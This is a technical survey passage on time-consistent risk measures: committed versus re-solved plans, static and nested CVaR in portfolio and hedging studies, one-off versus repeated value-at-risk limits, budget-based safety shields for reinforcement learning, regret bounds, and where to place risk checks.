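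The construction works equally well for opposite policies, making each time consistent under its own measure. For example, the risky policy loses 100 with probability 0.05, and the steady one always loses 10. If the large loss happens only in storms, the construction justifies the risky policy by comparing the two in good weather, where the steady policy loses 10 more. It justifies the steady policy by comparing them in storms, where the risky policy loses 90 more.

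The assumption is also weaker than it sounds, because it compares costs one step at a time. In the travel example, the roads from A to B and from A to B′ each take 10 minutes. From B′, the road to B takes 5 minutes, less than any road straight to C. The route A–B′–B–C therefore meets the assumption. Under the construction, it counts as optimal at every stage, tied with A–B–C, although it always takes five minutes longer.

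Shapiro and Li acknowledge that their risk measures depend on the given policy and on more than the distribution of losses. Consistency can rule anything out only if the designer fixes the risk measure before choosing the policy, and the measure assigns the same risk to any two plans with the same distribution of losses.

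## What time consistency costs and what it saves

Requiring a plan to be time-consistent, so that nobody will later have a reason to change it, usually lowers performance somewhat. Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on what would otherwise keep the agent to its original plan.

### Committing and re-solving

Judged from the start, the best pre-committed plan is the best of all permitted plans. Time consistency is an extra condition, so the consistent plans are a subset of the permitted ones, and the best plan in a subset cannot beat the best plan overall:

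$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{\text{consistent}}} J_0(\pi) \ \le\ \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J_0(\pi),$$

where $J_0$ is the score as seen from the start. Dang and Chen (2026), in *Multi-period Mean-Buffered Probability of Exceedance in Defined Contribution Portfolio Optimization*, make this point about pension savings.

The inequality assumes that the agent carries out the plan. If the agent will re-solve the problem partway through, the pre-committed plan is not really an option. In the travel example, the committed traveller averages 71.2 minutes and the consistent one 72, but a traveller who starts on the committed plan and then re-solves averages 77. Compared with the consistent plan, committing saves 0.8 minutes if the traveller keeps to the plan and adds 5 otherwise, so it is the better choice only if the traveller keeps to it on at least 86% of trips.

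A trained policy often commits to its original plan by default, because a neural network with frozen weights does not re-solve the optimisation problem. Chen and Dang (2026), in *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, note that training all decisions together from the starting point gives the pre-committed plan whenever the objective does not split into steps. The commitment ends if the operator retrains the network midway or the system includes a planner that searches for a new plan at every step.

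However, a planner that keeps the original CVaR threshold has no reason to deviate. Dang and Chen note that this also holds when the objective mixes mean and CVaR.

### The gap in portfolio problems

Most measurements of the gap between time-consistent and pre-committed plans come from finance. *Mean-Variance Policy for Discrete-Time Cone Constrained Markets* (Cui, Li and Li, 2018) describes a numerical comparison by Wang and Forsyth (2011), in which consistent plans gave investors a worse trade-off between expected return and variance than pre-committed ones. The gap narrowed when investors could not go bankrupt or could not sell borrowed shares. Constraints like these remove many of the plans that only a committed investor could use, and when only one plan is permitted, the gap disappears.

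Part of the gain from commitment, when measured by variance, is not worth having, because variance also penalises unusually good results. Cui and colleagues describe a revised plan that achieves the same mean and variance of final wealth as the pre-committed plan, while also letting the investor take out spare cash along the way.

With CVaR, time consistency can make a plan unresponsive to changes in wealth. Dang and Chen report earlier work by Forsyth on investors who trade off mean against CVaR without borrowing or short selling. When the investor put in a single lump sum, the consistent plan did not depend on how wealth had developed, and it did little or no better than keeping a constant share in stocks. This happens because a consistent investor chooses a new shortfall threshold at every rebalancing date. Someone who has lost half of their savings then aims for a lower minimum, although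 most savers have a fixed minimum in mind.

Dang and Chen's remedy is to fix the threshold in money with the *buffered probability of exceedance*, the fraction of worst cases whose average equals that threshold. CVaR instead fixes the fraction and gives the average. For the risky policy that loses 100 with probability 0.05, the worst half of cases has an average loss of 10, so the buffered probability at 10 is 50%. In tests with parameters from 88 years of US market data, consistent plans based on this measure closely resembled the pre-committed ones. They had better results in both tails than consistent mean-CVaR plans with the same average wealth, but a lower median. How much is lost by requiring consistency therefore depends heavily on what the decision maker holds fixed when solving again.

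*Time-Consistent Asset Allocation for Risk Measures in a Lévy Market* (Fießinger and Stadje, 2026) allows for sudden jumps in prices. Its consistent investor held less of the risky asset than the pre-committed one. The difference was larger over short periods, and larger for value at risk than for variance. Under the paper's assumptions, the consistent plan is deterministic, so the investor could write down all the holdings in advance, much as in Forsyth's lump-sum case.

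#### Hedging with a nested measure

The most direct comparison of static and nested CVaR comes from Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*. Their agent sells a one-year option on four bank shares for about \$12, then trades the shares every day to offset the option's changing value. One version minimises the static CVaR of the final loss. Six others minimise a nested CVaR, applied day by day, and differ only in the formula that trains their risk estimates. The table gives the average loss in dollars over the worst 5% of 10,000 simulated runs, for agents trained at the 95% level:

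| Time left on the option at the start of the test | Static agent | Nested agents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.16 | 4.84 to 5.37 |
| 10 months | 4.16 | 4.34 to 4.84 |
| 6 months | 4.35 | 3.64 to 3.98 |
| 2 months | 4.63 | 3.58 to 3.68 |

Over the full year, nesting raised the tail loss by at least 16%. It also turned an average profit of \$0.22 into an average loss of about \$1.10. When the test began with six months or less to go, every nested agent had a smaller tail loss than the static agent. The static agent had been trained on the full-year result, and its policy near the end of the year performed poorly when the test started there.

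These figures reflect training error as well as the performance lost to time consistency. At the 99% level, four of the six nested agents beat the static agent over the full year on the static agent's objective. A perfectly trained static agent would have done at least as well as any of them, since it could have followed the same policy. The inputs also left out the running profit or loss, which a static CVaR plan generally needs, and each setting had only one training run.

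### A limit tested once and a limit tested repeatedly

Value at risk gives the clearest evidence on how the timing of a check changes behaviour. Basak and Shapiro (2001), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management*, study an investor whose risk limit is checked only at the start. The probability that final wealth falls below a stated floor must be at most $\alpha$. The investor can insure against any outcome, and insurance against a crash costs the most.

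The best plan is to leave exactly the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes uninsured. In the intermediate outcomes, the investor ends up exactly at the floor. The money for this insurance comes from all the other outcomes, including the crashes. Basak and Shapiro's illustration has a starting wealth of 1, a floor of 0.9, an $\alpha$ of 1% and a one-year horizon. Their formulas then give:

| | No limit | One-off limit |
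|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending below 0.9 | 28% | 1% |
| Average shortfall below 0.9, over all outcomes | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| Average final wealth in the worst 1% of outcomes | 0.40 | 0.35 |

The limit greatly reduces ordinary losses but makes the largest ones worse. No outcome lies between 0.40 and 0.9. Basak and Shapiro prove that, for a standard class of investors, expected losses in the extreme region are at least as large as they would be with no limit.

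Suppose the plan is checked again halfway through the year, after the market has fallen so far that an investor without a limit would have lost half of their wealth. The plan complied at the start, but its chance of ending below the floor is now 27%. It also holds a larger share in stocks than the unrestricted investor would, to improve the chance of getting back to the floor.

Cuoco, He and Isaenko (2008), in *Optimal Dynamic Trading Strategies with Risk Limits*, reach the opposite conclusion about a different limit. Their trader must satisfy a value-at-risk limit at every moment, calculated over a short period ahead with the current portfolio held fixed. Under this limit, the trader does not take more risk in any state, and extreme losses do not become more likely. The two results are compatible because the earlier one concerns a one-off limit on final wealth, which can enlarge the worst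 losses.

Repetition works here because the returns on a fixed portfolio of shares are close to normal over a short period. For a normal distribution, the average loss in the worst 5% of cases is always about 1.25 times the value at risk (measured from the mean), so capping one caps the other. This relationship no longer holds if a single action can cause a rare disaster. The risky policy that loses 100 with probability 0.05 has a 95% value at risk of 0, so it passes every check, yet the chance of at least one loss over 20 deliveries is 64%.

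Another way to fix a one-off limit is to use a measure that counts the size of losses, so that a single check can control large ones. Basak and Shapiro also study a cap on the expected size of losses, weighted by the cost of insuring against them. Under this cap, the investor partially insures against the worst outcomes. Compared with an unrestricted investor, they have more wealth in those outcomes and never hold a larger share in stocks.

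### Turning a total budget into step limits

A controller can enforce a total limit during use by converting it into a limit for each step. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, does this with the Constraint Projection Safety Shield. For an episode of $T$ steps with a total budget $B$, each step goes as follows:

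1. The trained policy proposes an action.
2. The shield takes the budget still unspent, $R_t$, and computes the step limit
$$\tau_t = \frac{R_t}{T-t}\; g_t .$$
The factor $g_t$ is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or changing quickly.
3. If the action's estimated cost is at most $\tau_t$, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield substitutes a fallback action.
4. The shield subtracts the actual cost from the budget.

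The total then stays within $B$ in every episode, not just on average, if the cost estimates are right and some fallback action always meets the limit. Tomashevskiy's proof also assumes that the step limits add up to no more than $B$, which is often false. With a budget of 10, ten steps, $g_t = 1$ and no costs incurred, the step limits rise from 1 to 10 and add up to about 29. The guarantee still holds because each step can use at most the fraction $1/(T-t)$ of the remaining budget, so it never becomes negative.

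The same arithmetic contradicts the paper's description of a shield that tightens as costs accumulate. No step can use more than its equal share, so the share left for each later step can only stay the same or grow. Only the traffic factor makes the shield stricter, unless a fallback action has already exceeded its limit.

Equal shares can leave much of the budget unused. In the example of the robot with three deliveries and a total cost limit of 7, the fast route adds 10, 7 and 5 to the reward and 5, 4 and 3 to the cost. If the policy always proposes the fast route, the step limits with $g_t = 1$ are 2.33, 3.5 and 7. The shield blocks the first two fast trips and permits only the third, which adds 5 to the reward. The best plan without randomness adds 12.

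Looking ahead reduces the waste. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the remaining budget with a learned estimate of all future cost. If that estimate assumed the safest continuation, the robot could take the fast route on its first delivery and add 10. In *ProSh*, Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) make the remaining risk budget part of the state, so the policy can learn when to use it.

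Tomashevskiy tested the shield on four simulated driving tasks, with the same trained policy in each comparison. The average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%. The smallest improvement was in merging traffic under the most changeable conditions, where the rate fell from 2.5% to 2.0%. The comparison does not include a shield with a fixed limit, so the gain may come from having any shield rather than from the budget rule. It also covers only safety metrics, so any loss of speed or reward is unknown.

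### What each kind of risk costs to learn

An agent that has to discover the environment's probabilities also pays for consistency in regret. For static CVaR, regret is the difference between the best achievable CVaR and that of the policy in use, added up over $K$ episodes. Here CVaR is the average reward over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, with total rewards between 0 and 1. The table omits logarithms and lower-order terms, and $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions:

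| Result for static CVaR | Regret |
|---|---|
| Lower bound for any algorithm | $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$ |
| Earlier upper bound, any distribution of rewards | $\sqrt{SAK}/\alpha$ |
| Earlier upper bound, smoothly spread rewards only | $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$ |
| 2026 upper bound, any distribution of rewards | $\sqrt{SAK/\alpha}$ |

Chen proved the 2026 result in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* and credits the others to Wang and colleagues. The earlier condition excluded tasks whose total reward takes only a few values, such as the delivery robot's. Chen shows that the same algorithm reaches the better rate without that condition.

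The proof uses the threshold $b$ in the definition of CVaR. A threshold of 0 always scores 0, so the learner never picks a $b$ with an estimated score below 0:

$$b - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}[\max(b-R,\,0)] \ge 0 .$$

The expected shortfall is therefore at most $\alpha b$, apart from estimation error. A quantity between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so the variance of the shortfall is also at most about $\alpha$. A smaller variance makes the shortfall easier to estimate.

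For the worst 5% of episodes ($\alpha = 0.05$), the factor in the bound falls from 20 to 4.5. Under the new bound, the learner needs about 20 times as many episodes as at $\alpha = 1$ to reach a given average regret, compared with 400 times as many under the earlier general bound. But the lower-order terms still contain $1/\alpha$. With 10 states, 10 actions and 10 steps, the leading term dominates only after about 40 billion episodes.

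#### Why nesting can be exponentially harder

Papers on regret often call nested CVaR *iterated CVaR*. Suppose at each step an episode ends well with probability $1-\alpha$ and otherwise moves to a worse state. Iterated CVaR counts only the worse branch each time, so its value depends entirely on the last state. With $H$ steps, an episode reaches that state with probability $\alpha^{H-1}$. For $\alpha = 0.1$ and five steps, this is one episode in 10,000.

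If two actions in the last state differ in value by $\Delta$, a learner needs about $1/\Delta^2$ visits to tell them apart, and hence about $1/(\alpha^{H-1}\Delta^2)$ episodes. Until then, it may lose $\Delta$ in every episode. The hardest case for $K$ episodes is a $\Delta$ just too small to detect, which gives a lower bound on regret of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{K}{\alpha^{H-1}}} .$$

There is also an upper bound. At each step, iterated CVaR can give a next state at most $1/\alpha$ times its real probability, so over the $H-1$ transitions the weight on a path grows by a factor of at most $1/\alpha^{H-1}$. Estimating the CVaR at a single step adds another factor of $1/\alpha$ to the error. For a finite problem, a standard optimistic learner then has regret of order at most $\sqrt{K/\alpha^{H+1}}$, leaving out logarithms and the size of the problem. The next table gives the factor that multiplies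 $\sqrt K$ in each bound, for episodes of 10 steps:

| Tail fraction | Static CVaR | Iterated CVaR, lower bound | Iterated CVaR, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 | 23 | 45 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 32,000 | 320,000 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 720,000 | 14 million |

The two kinds of regret measure losses against different objectives, so the columns can be used to compare how learning difficulty grows, but not how much reward is lost. The exponential growth requires states that are both rare and important. If every state a policy can reach appears in at least a fraction $w$ of its episodes, $1/w$ can replace $1/\alpha^{H-1}$ in the upper bound.

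Milder nested measures reduce the problem without removing it. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, use *mini-batch* measures, which draw $N$ possible next states and, in the simplest version, take the expected value of the worst one. With $N = 2$, the policy that loses 100 with probability 0.05 has a risk of 9.75, between its mean of 5 and its CVaR of 100. Their upper bound on regret is of order

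$$d^{3/2} H N^{H-1}\sqrt K,$$

where $d$ is the number of features that describe a state and action. For 10 steps, $N^{H-1}$ is 512 when $N = 2$ and a billion when $N = 10$.

Estimation is difficult even with a simulator. Zhang and Godin's hedging agents used a risk measure nested over 252 daily steps. For one agent, the network that had guided training estimated the nested risk at 108, while a separate method estimated it at 154. A risk limit checked with the network's estimate would have been much too easy to meet.

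### Where to put the checks

Checking a policy once before use is enough if the limit applies to results over many episodes, the policy stays frozen, conditions stay the same, and nobody will re-solve the problem partway through. This is the case for a company that wants to limit the average cost across its delivery fleet. If rare large losses matter, the check should use a measure that counts their size, such as CVaR, because a plan can score better under a one-off value-at-risk limit by making them larger.

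Checks have to continue during use if the operator may retrain the policy, if conditions may change, or if people exposed to the risk later are entitled to the same protection as those exposed at the start. To find out whether the agent is keeping to its plan, an inspector should compare the remaining risk with a budget recorded in advance. Applying the original limit afresh tests whether the risk is acceptable now, and a plan that was optimal at the start may fail that test. Fresh limits also need a cap on total risk, since twelve monthly checks that each allow an independent 5% chance of failure together allow a 46% chance of at least one failure.

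A nested training objective makes sense when the agent will re-optimise at each stage and must behave well from every stage onwards, as when a hedging desk takes over positions partway through. The designer can make learning easier by nesting at fewer points. With a tail fraction of 50%, the lower-bound factor is 45 for twelve monthly stages but only 2.8 for four quarterly ones, although the plan is then consistent only at the quarterly dates. If a strict cap on each episode's cost is acceptable, a nested measure is unnecessary, because an agent that carries the unspent budget forward can re-solve at any time without breaking the cap.
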